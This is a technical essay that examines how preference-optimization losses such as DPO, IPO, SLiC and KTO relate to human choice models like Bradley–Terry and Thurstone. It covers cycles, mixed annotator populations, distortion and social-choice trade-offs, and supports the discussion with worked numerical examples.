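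In *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) compared concave, convex and logistic value functions for image generators and found that the logistic one worked best. They adopted prospect theory's reference point but considered it unclear whether the theory's other assumptions about behaviour apply. The way they converted pairs into labels also matters a great deal, because they counted an image as desirable if anyone had preferred it at least once. An image that won one comparison and lost ten would therefore be used in training as a good example.

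Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, used KTO as a baseline for factual questions, with labels based on whether the model's reasoning had led to the correct answer. On SciQ, a set of science questions, KTO scored higher than supervised fine-tuning with Qwen3-8B (69.3% against 68.2%) but lower with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (28.5% against 36.1%). The researchers did not test DPO. Because the labels did not depend on anyone's approval, these figures measure KTO as a training method but do not test its account of how people choose.

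In *Humanline*, Liu, Ethayarajh and colleagues return to the weighting function missing from KTO. They argue that training should use responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be, and propose approximating this with two changes to an existing loss. Every few steps, they replace the reference policy with a recent version of the policy being trained. They also limit the measured change in each token's probability relative to the reference. They prove that, under limiting conditions, PPO's clipping is a special case of sampling according to perceived probabilities.

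On an instruction-following test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the usual forms of DPO, KTO and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high with fresh samples from the policy as with a fixed data set. The modified losses closed this gap with the fixed data, provided that its responses were reasonably likely under the reference policy. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference policy.

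The link to human perception is weaker. Liu and colleagues assume that people distort the probabilities of texts as they do those of monetary prizes, and say that nothing guarantees this. A reward model, not people, scored the responses in the instruction-following experiments. The modified form of GRPO also allowed much less frequent sampling on mathematical problems, where the reward was based on correctness and formatting. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because reasoning happens in language, but a purely technical benefit from a more recent reference policy would explain both results.

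Adding perceived probabilities would not give KTO a choice model either. Changing a response's weight in training multiplies both terms of its average loss by the same factor. With z₀ fixed, this scales the gradient on the response's log-ratio, but the gradient still changes sign at an approval share of λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U).

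## Whether a loss determines a single choice model

DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss give each preference probability its own best margin, so each implies a link function, whereas SLiC's hinge and KTO's value function imply none. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) denies that a loss is tied to any particular choice model. Its main theorem pairs any strictly increasing loss shape with any strictly increasing choice function, and the paper concludes that designers of new losses "can completely forget the human choice part". The theorem is correct, but it covers only half of a loss. Training also uses the other half, which still determines how to turn margins into probabilities.

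### Strictly proper losses

The theorem builds on work by the statistician L. J. Savage, who in 1971 studied how to make people report probabilities honestly. Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p and pays A(p) if it happens and B(p) if it does not. If the true probability is η, the expected payment is

η·A(p) + (1 − η)·B(p).

The loss is proper if the honest report, p = η, always minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected loss. The log loss, with A(p) = −log p and B(p) = −log(1 − p), is strictly proper. So is the squared loss, with A(p) = (1 − p)² and B(p) = p². The absolute error, with A(p) = 1 − p and B(p) = p, is not proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% minimises the expected loss by reporting 100%.

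For smooth losses, setting the derivative to zero at p = η gives

B'(p) = −A'(p)·p / (1 − p).

Choosing A therefore determines B, apart from a constant. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) extends this theory to predictions that are not probabilities. A link function turns the prediction into a probability, and a proper loss is applied to that probability. DPO combines the logistic link function with the log loss.

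### Choice axioms and abstention

Zhou and colleagues derive their choice models from conditions on choice probabilities, without assuming any noise. The conditions come from a 1974 theory by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne, which required a continuous range of options. Zhou and colleagues fill the gaps between responses with lotteries. If one response beats a third response, y, 30% of the time and another beats it 90% of the time, a lottery that picks either of the two with equal probability beats y 60% of the time.

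The central condition is monotonicity. Suppose a beats b at least as often as a' beats b', and b beats c at least as often as b' beats c'. Then a must beat c at least as often as a' beats c'. Together with the other conditions, this implies that the probability that y beats y' is F(u(y) − u(y')), where u is the value of a response and F is strictly increasing.

Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model both have this form, but the earlier example with 80% on all three pairs does not. In that example, a beats b as often as it beats c, so monotonicity requires b and c to have equal scores, yet b beats c in 80% of judgements. Cycles also do not fit this form. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a single score per response can match the direction of every majority unless the majorities form a cycle. "Any choice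 model" in *DPO Unchained* thus means any strictly increasing link function applied to one score per response.

The remaining conditions allow annotators to abstain when they find two responses incomparable, so F(d) and F(−d) may add up to less than one. The conditions also limit when annotators can abstain. If people always choose when comparing a zoo or a maze with a library, and prefer both to the library, they must also be willing to choose between the zoo and the maze.

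SimPO, a variant of DPO, subtracts a positive constant γ from the margin d before applying the logistic loss. This constant has a meaning if annotators can abstain. They pick y with probability σ(d − γ), pick y' with probability σ(−d − γ), and otherwise abstain. With γ = 1 and two equally good responses, 27% of annotators pick each and 46% abstain. At a margin of 3, only 10% abstain. This is more plausible than the "no answer" reading of the hinge, in which abstention becomes more common again at large margins.

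However, SimPO's loss cannot recover this model from a data set that omits abstentions. At a true margin of 1, 50% pick y and 12% pick y', so 81% of the recorded judgements favour y. The loss is then smallest at a margin of 2.21 instead of 1.

### The theorem and the missing half

Theorem 4.3 starts with a loss φ that falls strictly as the margin grows and a strictly increasing link function F. In the notation used here, and without abstention, the proof has three steps:

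1. Turn the margin into a probability, p = F(d). Each p comes from only one margin, F⁻¹(p).
2. Write the cost of a judgement for y as A(p) = φ(F⁻¹(p)). This cost falls as p rises.
3. Construct B(p) from A(p) so that the two together are strictly proper.

Zhou and colleagues write B as an integral, which works even if φ has corners. The proof does not require φ to be convex. Most preference losses are convex, which makes them easier to minimise.

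Take the exponential loss, φ(d) = exp(−d), and the Bradley–Terry model. The steps give A(p) = (1 − p)/p and B(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which is simply d. The average cost is

η·exp(−d) + (1 − η)·d,

and it is smallest at d = log(η/(1 − η)), or 1.39 for an 80% majority. The exponential loss and Bradley–Terry are therefore compatible in the sense of the theorem.

In training, however, a judgement for y' adds exp(d) to the loss, not d, because the data list the winner first and *DPO Unchained* applies the same function φ to every record. The best margin is therefore 0.69, as found earlier. The Bradley–Terry formula, σ(d), turns this margin into 67%, although 80% of annotators prefer y. The correct formula here is σ(2d), which gives 80%.

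If F treats the two responses symmetrically, the theorem's proper loss matches the training loss only when B(p) equals A(1 − p), apart from a constant. The log loss meets this condition, so DPO's margins recover Bradley–Terry probabilities. A developer could make the exponential example work by using both A and B and listing either response first equally often, but this would change the training loss to ½(exp(−d) − d).

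Reid and Williamson showed that, for a smooth pairwise loss, the formula used earlier to find DPO's link function gives the only consistent way to read margins as preference probabilities. The link function may not be unique where the loss is flat. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) gives a condition that doesn't require smoothness. A link function fits a loss if and only if it matches each preference probability η with a margin that minimises the average loss under η.

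The problem is starkest for KTO's curve applied to pairs, φ(d) = 1 − σ(d). This loss falls strictly, so Theorem 4.3 pairs it with Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model and every other admissible choice function. Yet its average cost is

η − (2η − 1)·σ(d),

which falls without end for any majority in favour of y, so no link function can recover the majority's size.

Zhou and colleagues tried a non-convex loss with a milder form of the same behaviour. It equals exp(−d) for margins above log(2/a) and levels off at a as the margin becomes very negative. Its best margin is the same as the exponential loss's for majorities up to a²/(a² + 4), and infinite for larger majorities. This threshold is 69%, 90% and 96% for a = 3, 6 and 10. 2-billion-parameter Gemma models trained with these three versions won 53.0%, 54.5% and 44.6% of comparisons against models trained with the exponential loss, averaged over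 only two runs and judged by another language model. These results suggest that a non-convex loss can train a usable model, but they don't measure whether its margins describe annotators.

### The three losses against the theorem's conditions

SLiC's hinge is flat beyond its margin, so it is not strictly monotone and Theorem 4.3 does not cover it. Zhou and colleagues reach only a hinge with its corner at zero, as the limit of the smooth losses

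½·(√(d² + μ²) − d)

when μ shrinks to zero. For positive μ, the best margin is 0.75μ for an 80% majority and 4.9μ for a 99% majority. Both shrink to zero with μ, and the link function approaches a sudden step from 0 to 1, which describes annotators without noise.

A similar smoothing works for SLiC's own hinge, which has its corner at δ. Reid and Williamson study the loss log(1 + exp(α(1 − d)))/α, which approaches a hinge with δ = 1 as α grows. The table gives the best margins for this smoothed loss.

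| Majority | α = 10 | α = 100 | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 99% | 1.46 | 1.05 | 1 |

The smoothed loss satisfies the theorem's condition and has a link function, but at α = 100 its margins are almost the same as the hinge's. Satisfying the condition therefore matters less than how much the margins differ between majorities of different sizes. If those differences are smaller than the errors from training, the margins contain no usable information about strength of preference.

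IPO's loss rises again when the margin exceeds its target, and Zhou and colleagues name the paper by Azar and colleagues as a case their theorem rules out. But if each pair can have its own margin, the best margin never exceeds the target. The squared loss is strictly decreasing over the range needed to read margins as probabilities, and it implies the linear choice model there. The rising part has an effect only when the margins of different pairs have to add up.

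*DPO Unchained* includes a modified version of IPO whose loss is zero when the margin exceeds the target and linear at low margins. This version suits annotators who never make a mistake. If they rank three responses, scores of 1/τ, 1/(2τ) and 0 reduce the modified loss to zero, whereas IPO's loss penalises the gap between the first and last responses because it exceeds the target.

The modified loss is flat beyond the target, so it too fails the condition of Theorem 4.3. It is covered instead by Theorem 4.4, which starts from a strictly proper loss and takes B(p) − A(p) as the margin, so the loss does determine the choice model. The margin is 2p − 1 for the squared loss, which is linear in p, and log(p/(1 − p)) for the log loss, which gives Bradley–Terry.

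Bareilles and colleagues also exclude SLiC and IPO, but for a different purpose. They prove that adding a judgement for y with a very small weight cannot lower y's margin over y', provided that the loss is smooth and such a judgement always pushes the margin up. SLiC's loss is not smooth, and under IPO's loss a judgement for y does not always push the margin up. DPO's loss meets both conditions.

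KTO's logistic curve is strictly monotone, but KTO applies it to single responses, while the theorem's choice functions compare two. The construction can still be tried on its labels. Let s be the value of σ(β(r − z₀)) and let a "desirable" label cost 1 − s, as in KTO with equal weights of 1. The matching cost of an "undesirable" label is

(1 − s) − log(1 − s).

With these two penalties, a response with 80% approval ends up at s = 0.8. KTO instead uses a penalty of s for the "undesirable" label, so its loss is the expected disagreement with a random annotator, and minimizing it drives s to 1.

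A loss implies a choice model only in the sense that it determines how to interpret the fitted margins. If a pairwise loss has a different best margin for each preference probability, only one link function converts those margins back into probabilities. Training can run even if annotators' choices don't follow that link function, and a developer who never interprets the margins may not need it.

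### Training on a false model

Pukdee and colleagues ask what Bradley–Terry training recovers without assuming that anyone chose according to the model. They start from the distribution of recorded winners and losers. Bradley–Terry fits such data exactly if, for every pair that the data compare,

(how often y beats y') / (how often y' beats y) = h(y) / h(y')

for some positive function h. Winners and losers from two independent sources always satisfy this, as mentioned earlier. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse: whenever Bradley–Terry fits, two independent sources could have produced the same preference probabilities. This gives developers a warning sign. If they create each winner by editing the loser, the two are strongly dependent, and the model may be wrong.

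To see what happens when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, they simulated two sets of preferences among 16 items. One set followed the model and the other did not, but both had the same best-fitting scores. The table shows the errors of a small network trained on each set.

| Preferences | Comparisons | Error in scores | Error in preference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 128 | 0.242 | 6.9 points |
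| Bradley–Terry | 131,072 | 0.098 | 2.8 points |
| Not Bradley–Terry | 128 | 0.253 | 10.2 points |
| Not Bradley–Terry | 131,072 | 0.073 | 6.6 points |

With more data, the scores approached the same target in both cases. The predicted probabilities remained very inaccurate only where the model was false. Stable scores are therefore not evidence that annotators follow Bradley–Terry, so a developer has to compare predicted preference probabilities with observed ones.

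The choice of comparisons also affects how well the scores carry over to new responses. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, a set of comparisons from Reddit, reached 78% accuracy, while models trained on two data sets that emphasise safety reached 74% and 75%. SHP gave smaller margins, but its comparisons better constrained the score differences that mattered in the test. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training pairs reached 82%.

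The correct answers in this test came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive and calls Bradley–Terry a "smooth surrogate" for them. Its developers use Bradley–Terry for convenience and don't claim that annotators follow it. Before training, they try to find inconsistent judgements and correct them or reduce their weight.

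### The 70% test

The choice models make different predictions even with only three responses. Suppose a beats b in 70% of judgements and b beats c in 70%. For each model, the table shows how often a would beat c and how often three independent judgements, one for each pair, would form a cycle.

| Choice model | a beats c | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | b beats a, c beats b, a beats c |
|---|---|---|---|
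| Bradley–Terry | 84.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Thurstone | 85.3% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Linear | 90.0% | 4.9% | 8.1% |

Annotators who share one ranking and choose without noise fail before the third comparison, because they would never split 70% to 30%.

Under Bradley–Terry, the two kinds of cycle are always equally likely. The odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so the two products of probabilities are equal. Comparing the number of cycles in each direction therefore tests the model without fitting any scores. The total number of cycles is much less informative, because annotators who follow Bradley–Terry perfectly would produce a cycle in 15% of these trials, even though a is clearly the best response and c the worst.

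*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large set of human preferences between long answers, reports cycles for language models used as judges, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Only repeated judgements of the same pairs could show whether these cycles are stable or come from noise.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) models noise in such judges by assuming that a language model flips a coin with probability α and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry, so no preference probability can exceed 1 − α/2. With α = 20%, the 70% test gives 82.0% for a over c, lower than any figure in the table.

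Telling the models apart can take a lot of data. Even if both 70% figures were known exactly, a standard test with an 80% chance of success would need about 300 judgements between a and c to distinguish Bradley–Terry from the linear model, and about 16,000 to distinguish it from Thurstone's model. Stronger preferences can make the second comparison easier. If a beats b and b beats c 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that a beats c 98.8% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts 99.5%, and about 1,500 judgements are enough to distinguish them.

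### Tests on human judgements

Asking the same person twice separates noise in that person's choices from differences between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot responses and judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had first called it "slightly better".

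Choice without noise would give 100% agreement in both cases. If a person's chance of picking the better response were the same on both days and for all pairs in a group, it would be about 85% for the first group and 71% for the second. The sample was only ten people, and they could also answer "about the same", which lowers the agreement. But the pattern fits the assumption, shared by all the link functions here, that stronger preferences are more consistent. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

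*WorldJen* (2026) found much steadier choices between generated videos. One annotator judged 750 pairs twice and agreed with their own earlier judgement on 673 of them, or 89.7%. The study also fitted Bradley–Terry to 2,696 votes by seven annotators on six video models. The fitted gap between even the best and worst models was only 1.49, which corresponds to a preference of 82%. Much of what a Bradley–Terry fit treats as noise may therefore come from differences between prompts and between people, though repeated judgements by one careful annotator are not enough to establish this.

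Makur and Singh (2025) test the link function directly in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*. They split a set of comparisons in two, fit scores to one half, and measure how far the predicted preference probabilities are from the data in the other half. They then compare this distance with a threshold that data simulated from the model would exceed only 5% of the time.

Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard, where visitors compare responses from two language models. For small groups of language models, about 10% of random splits exceeded the threshold under both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone choice models. For the 21 language models with the most votes, about 60% did.

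This is evidence against both choice models for large groups, but it does not favour either. It may also overstate how badly they fit people's judgements of quality. Makur and Singh kept track of which response visitors saw first, so a habit of favouring the first response would count as a failure of the choice model. Their test also becomes more sensitive as the number of language models grows. Each item was a language model, whose win rate averages over many prompts and visitors, whereas DPO's link function concerns two responses to one prompt.

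None of these studies collected enough human judgements on the same three responses to run the 70% test. *WorldJen* has votes on all its pairs, but fewer than four per pair on average. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated data set of intransitive human preferences. Such a data set could show whether people's majorities form stable cycles that no link function can reproduce.

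## Annotators who disagree with one another

A group of annotators can fit none of these choice models even if each one ranks the responses consistently and never makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a above b above c, and the other 40% rank b above c above a. Then 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and everyone prefers b to c. The majority winner is a, even though 40% of annotators rank it last and everyone ranks b first or second.

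The results for this example are direct calculations from the loss functions, not published findings. The calculations assume that the data contain each pair equally often, that each response can have any score, and that nothing besides the loss affects training. They therefore omit, for example, SLiC's regularisation term.

### One population, four losses

**DPO.** At the minimum of DPO's loss, the fitted model predicts the correct total number of wins for each response. Let A and B be β times the margins of a and b over c. The conditions for a and b are

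σ(A − B) + σ(A) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, and

σ(B − A) + σ(B) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4.

The solution is A = 1.24 and B = 1.55, so DPO's scores are 1.55/β for b, 1.24/β for a and 0 for c. The fitted probability that a beats b is 42%, although 60% of annotators prefer a to b.

**IPO.** If each pair could have its own margin, the best margins would be 0.1/τ for a over b, 0.1/τ for a over c and 0.5/τ for b over c. Least squares gives each response the average of its target margins against all three responses, counting zero against itself:

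- a: (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3τ = 0.067/τ
- b: (−0.1 + 0.5 + 0)/3τ = 0.133/τ
- c: (−0.1 − 0.5 + 0)/3τ = −0.2/τ

IPO therefore puts b above a by 0.067/τ and above c by 0.333/τ.

**SLiC's hinge.** The unanimous preference for b over c keeps b at least δ above c. If b is exactly δ above c, raising a from c's level to b's reduces the loss from both of a's comparisons, each at a rate of 0.2. Raising a further still reduces the loss from the comparison with b at 0.2, but increases the loss from the comparison with c at 0.4, so the loss is lowest when a is level with b. Moving b or c away from these positions also increases the loss, so this tie is the only minimum.

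When pairs are split into labels for KTO, *a* is "desirable" in 60% of its labels, *b* in 70% and *c* in 20%. With equal weights, the approval threshold is 50%, so training pushes *a* and *b* up and *c* down. If λ_U is twice λ_D, the threshold rises to 67% and training pushes *a* down too.

The table shows the resulting policies when the reference policy makes all three responses equally likely, β = τ = δ = 1, and KTO's z₀ stays at zero.

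| Loss | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| IPO | 35% | 38% | 27% |
| Hinge | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| KTO, equal weights | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| KTO, λ_U = 2·λ_D | 0% | 100% | 0% |

None of the losses puts the majority winner first. The theorem that a KTO update favours the majority's choice does not apply here, because it covers only two responses. With only a and b, DPO would put a above b by 0.41/β. Adding c, which nobody ranks first, reverses their order because b beats c more often than a does.

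### How often the weak response appears

Now suppose both responses in each pair are drawn independently from a distribution μ that gives a and b 45% each and c 10%. The average win rate is 55.5% for a, 50.5% for b and 23% for c. IPO now puts a above b by 0.05/τ and above c by 0.325/τ. DPO also puts a first, with scores of 1.49/β for a, 1.29/β for b and 0 for c. Under the hinge, pairs of a and b are common enough to outweigh pairs of a and c, so the scores are 2δ for a, δ for b and 0 for c.

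The order depends on c's share of μ. a's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than b's when the opponent is a or b, and 40 points lower when the opponent is c. If c's share is m, a's overall lead over b is therefore 0.1 − 0.5m, which is positive when m is below 20%. DPO has the same threshold when the draws are independent, because it then ranks responses by average win rate. The hinge also has this threshold if a and b are equally common.

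KTO with equal weights still pushes both a and b up. If λ_U is twice λ_D, all three responses fall below the threshold. A language model could then move probability to responses that no annotator has judged.

### Cycles

Suppose instead that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each in 70% of judgements. If the data contain each pair equally often, every response wins half of its comparisons. DPO therefore returns the reference policy, as IPO does.

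A whole range of policies minimizes the hinge loss. While every margin lies between −δ and δ, increasing a margin in the majority's direction reduces that pair's loss at a rate of 0.4. The three margins around the cycle add up to zero, so the changes in loss cancel out. Any scores within δ of one another therefore have the same loss. With δ = 1, SLiC gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% the same loss as a third each.

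Suppose KTO weights "desirable" and "undesirable" labels equally, and each response gets as many of one as of the other. The average loss is then the same at every log-ratio, so the average gradient is zero. Individual labels still move the policy, but in no consistent direction, so the result depends on where training starts and on the order of the examples.

Sampling opponents unevenly breaks the tie under DPO and IPO. If μ draws a half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, the average win rates are 50% for a, 45% for b and 55% for c. Both methods then rank c first because it beats a, the most common opponent.

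Annotators can produce a cycle together even if each of them ranks the responses consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* points out that three annotators are enough. If they rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. If every annotator is consistent, the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds, because each ranking agrees with at most two of them. For all three to reach 70%, at least 10% of annotators must themselves choose in a cycle, perhaps because they judge different pairs by different qualities.

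A single language model used as an annotator can also behave like a mixed group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that, across seven models and four tasks, a mixture of orderings often explained a model's inconsistent choices better than a single set of values did. In a case study of moral dilemmas, models with different overall rankings could still share some underlying orderings.

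### Measuring the mismatch with triangle-curl

Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences depart from Bradley–Terry by adding up the log-odds around three responses. If g(y, y') is log(η/(1 − η)) for y over y', the curl is

g(a, b) + g(b, c) + g(c, a).

Margins add up under Bradley–Terry, so the sum is zero. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Wills and colleagues prove that it is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds, provided the log-odds are finite and have a finite average square.

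They also relate triangle-curl to the excess loss, which is the gap between DPO's lowest possible loss and the lowest loss if every pair could have its own margin. With unrestricted scores, the excess loss is at most

triangle-curl / 24.

If the actual and fitted preference probabilities all lie strictly between ε and 1 − ε, it is at least

ε² × triangle-curl / 6.

A network of limited size adds another term to the upper bound, which shrinks as the network grows.

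The 70% cycle illustrates how tight these bounds are. Each log-odds is log(7/3), or 0.85, so the curl is 2.54 and its square is 6.46. Three uniform draws are all different with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero whenever a response repeats, so triangle-curl is 6.46 × 2/9, or 1.44. The actual excess loss is 0.055, compared with an upper bound of 0.060 and a lower bound of 0.022 as ε approaches 0.3.

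Consistently ordered preferences can have a larger curl than a cycle. If 99% of annotators prefer a to b, 99% prefer b to c and 99% prefer a to c, the curl is 4.60, well above that of the 70% cycle. The 60/40 example falls outside the theory because the log-odds of b over c are infinite. If 1% of the judgements between b and c favoured c, the example's curl would also be 4.60.

Wills and colleagues remark that the same test applies to other methods that use differences between scores. For these methods, the test replaces the log-odds with the margins that would minimise the loss if each pair could have its own margin. A result of zero means that a single set of scores can reproduce all those margins. The effect of a nonzero result on the excess loss depends on which loss is used.

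For IPO, this gives the linear choice model's condition that the probabilities themselves add up:

η(a, b) + η(b, c) + η(c, a) = 1.5.

In the 60/40 example, the sum is 0.6 + 1 + 0.4 = 2. Wills and colleagues show that one third of triangle-curl is the average squared distance from the margins to the nearest set of score differences. IPO's loss is this squared distance plus a constant, so its excess loss is exactly one third of the triangle-curl of its best margins, or 0.0185/τ² in the example.

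For noisy majorities, the hinge's target margin for each pair is δ or −δ. Scores can never meet all three targets among three responses, because the margins around the loop must sum to zero and three targets of δ or −δ cannot. Scores can still match the targets' signs unless the majorities cycle, but minimizing the hinge loss may not find such scores, as in the 60/40 example, where a and b tie. KTO has no target margin for a pair, so the test does not apply to it.

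### Opposing tastes can look like indifference

A Bradley–Terry model can fit the pooled choices of some mixed groups well and still misrepresent everyone in them. Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate this with two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A simulated data set records their choices between coffees at different temperatures, but not who made each choice. A model that assumes a single annotator learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them enjoys.

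For example, suppose two annotators follow the Luce choice rule. One gives iced, lukewarm and hot coffee weights of 90, 9 and 1, and the other gives them weights of 1, 9 and 90. The first picks iced over lukewarm in 91% of judgements and the second does so in 10%, so the average is 50.5%. By symmetry, hot beats lukewarm equally often, and hot and iced are tied. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, a policy trained with DPO serves lukewarm coffee 33% of the time. If there were instead a single annotator who liked iced and hot coffee equally, with weights of 45.5, 9 and 45.5, that annotator would pick iced over lukewarm in 83% of judgements, and the trained policy would serve lukewarm coffee only 9% of the time.

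Triangle-curl is zero whether a probability near one half comes from indifference or from two strong preferences that cancel out. The test shows whether the pooled choices fit Bradley–Terry, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in language models trained on sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark. They trained one model on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and used both as simulated annotators. The annotators' choices depended on the average log-probability per token, which avoids a built-in preference for short sentences. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths up to 50 tokens, supplied 32,768 pairs of sentences.

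When one of the two annotators, picked at random, judged each pair, the adapted model wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator model did. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the adapted model learned to write both. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

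### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much a mixed population can lose when training replaces it with one average annotator. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between responses according to Bradley–Terry with those utilities. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it returns, for the population that makes this ratio largest.

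A constant k, which Gölz and colleagues write as β, determines how closely choices follow utility. At k = 4.6, a user picks a response with a utility of 1 over one with a utility of 0 in 99% of judgements. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)),

which is about 2.34 at k = 4.6. This holds even with unlimited data.

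The proof uses a population in which every pair is tied. For example, suppose that k = 4.6 and that 18.7% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all the others. The other 81.3% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it has less than ten times the effect on votes because the logistic curve flattens. The two groups therefore balance, and the special response wins 50% of its comparisons. Its average utility is 0.187, compared with 0.081 for the others, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from them.

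When no KL constraint limits the policy, DPO's distortion is at most the square of this bound, which is 5.5 at k = 4.6. For large k, its distortion is at least about twice the bound. Nash learning, which searches for the equilibrium policies described for online IPO, achieves the bound exactly. The guarantee also holds when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy and for any distribution of comparisons.

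DPO loses its guarantee when such a constraint applies, and its distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c, in which nearly all comparisons involve c but the reference policy almost never produces it. For example, let k be 10 and let c be 22,000 times as common in the comparisons as a or b. Of every 10,000 users, 9,997 have utilities of 0.1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c. The other three have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a and c.

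Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of the tiny minority. DPO therefore scores b above a, although 73% of users would pick a in a direct comparison and a's average utility is more than 300 times b's. Raising c would be best for users, but the constraint allows little more than a choice between a and b.

The case is deliberately extreme and requires a large mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large DPO's distortion can be when the two distributions are the same. They also show that there is no bound if the responses in a pair are not drawn independently, which matters for data sets whose developers choose pairs deliberately.

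Mohri and Zhong suggest that smaller target margins on controversial pairs might reduce distortion. But their method sets the margin by how much the two responses differ in meaning, so it would shrink the margin on a controversial pair only if the responses happened to be similar.

### Finer distinctions between responses

So far, every response has had its own score, but a neural network computes the score from features of the response, so responses with the same features must have the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the excess loss into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as identical, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce among the responses the model does distinguish.

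In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss is zero and all of the excess loss is agreement cost. If the features merge the first and third responses, the merged response ties with the second and the cycle no longer appears.

With uniform draws, the total excess loss in this example is 0.038 in both cases. Merging the responses only moves the loss from one term to the other, so a coarse model can show no sign of a cycle that exists in the annotators' preferences.

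Dong and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that richer features can worsen the total fit. They tested this on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

But if the richer features preserve every distinction that the coarser ones make, as their theory assumes, the model can still produce any set of scores it could produce with the coarser features, so an exact minimiser of the loss can't do worse with the richer ones. The increase in the total must come from the fitting procedure, from features that lose some distinctions, or from limits on the scores, such as those in their lower bound. Their result about DPO is safer to use as an explanation of where the error comes from than as a reason to choose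 a less expressive model.

### Average win rate or majority winner

The 60/40 example illustrates an old dispute in voting theory over whether to choose the response with the highest average win rate or the majority winner. With independent draws, DPO and IPO both favour responses with higher average win rates. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training does the same even when an unrecorded factor, such as the annotator's identity, affects the judgements.

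One argument for average win rates is that they reward a response that most people find acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support or dominance in pairwise contests. In the 60/40 example, choosing b over a gives the majority a response one place lower in its ranking and the minority a response two places higher. If each place is worth the same to everyone, b gives more satisfaction in total. If places differ in worth, b is still better in total when the minority's average gain per person is more than 1.5 times the majority's average loss. Rankings don't measure the size of these gains and losses, so the case for b depends on an assumption about how much people care.

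Average win rates also exist for every population, even when majority preferences form a cycle and there is no majority winner. But *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) objects that always producing the response with the highest average win rate in such cases hides the lack of consensus.

The case for the majority winner is that its majority over another response does not depend on what else is in the data. Developers can raise b's average win rate above a's by adding weak responses, or reverse the order by removing them, without changing anybody's opinion. In a direct vote between the two, 60% would still choose a. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can leave a large group dissatisfied, erase rare but important preferences, and invite annotators to manipulate the result. In the example, if the majority falsely ranked c above b, then with equal numbers of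 comparisons b's average win rate would fall below those of a and c, and a would come first.

Majority rule can also disadvantage minorities, since it would choose *a* even if the 40% who rank it last found it seriously harmful and the 60% barely preferred it to *b*. The tied population that Gölz and colleagues construct is a problem for both rules. If votes tip slightly against the special response, it loses to every alternative and has the lowest average win rate, although it still has the highest average utility.

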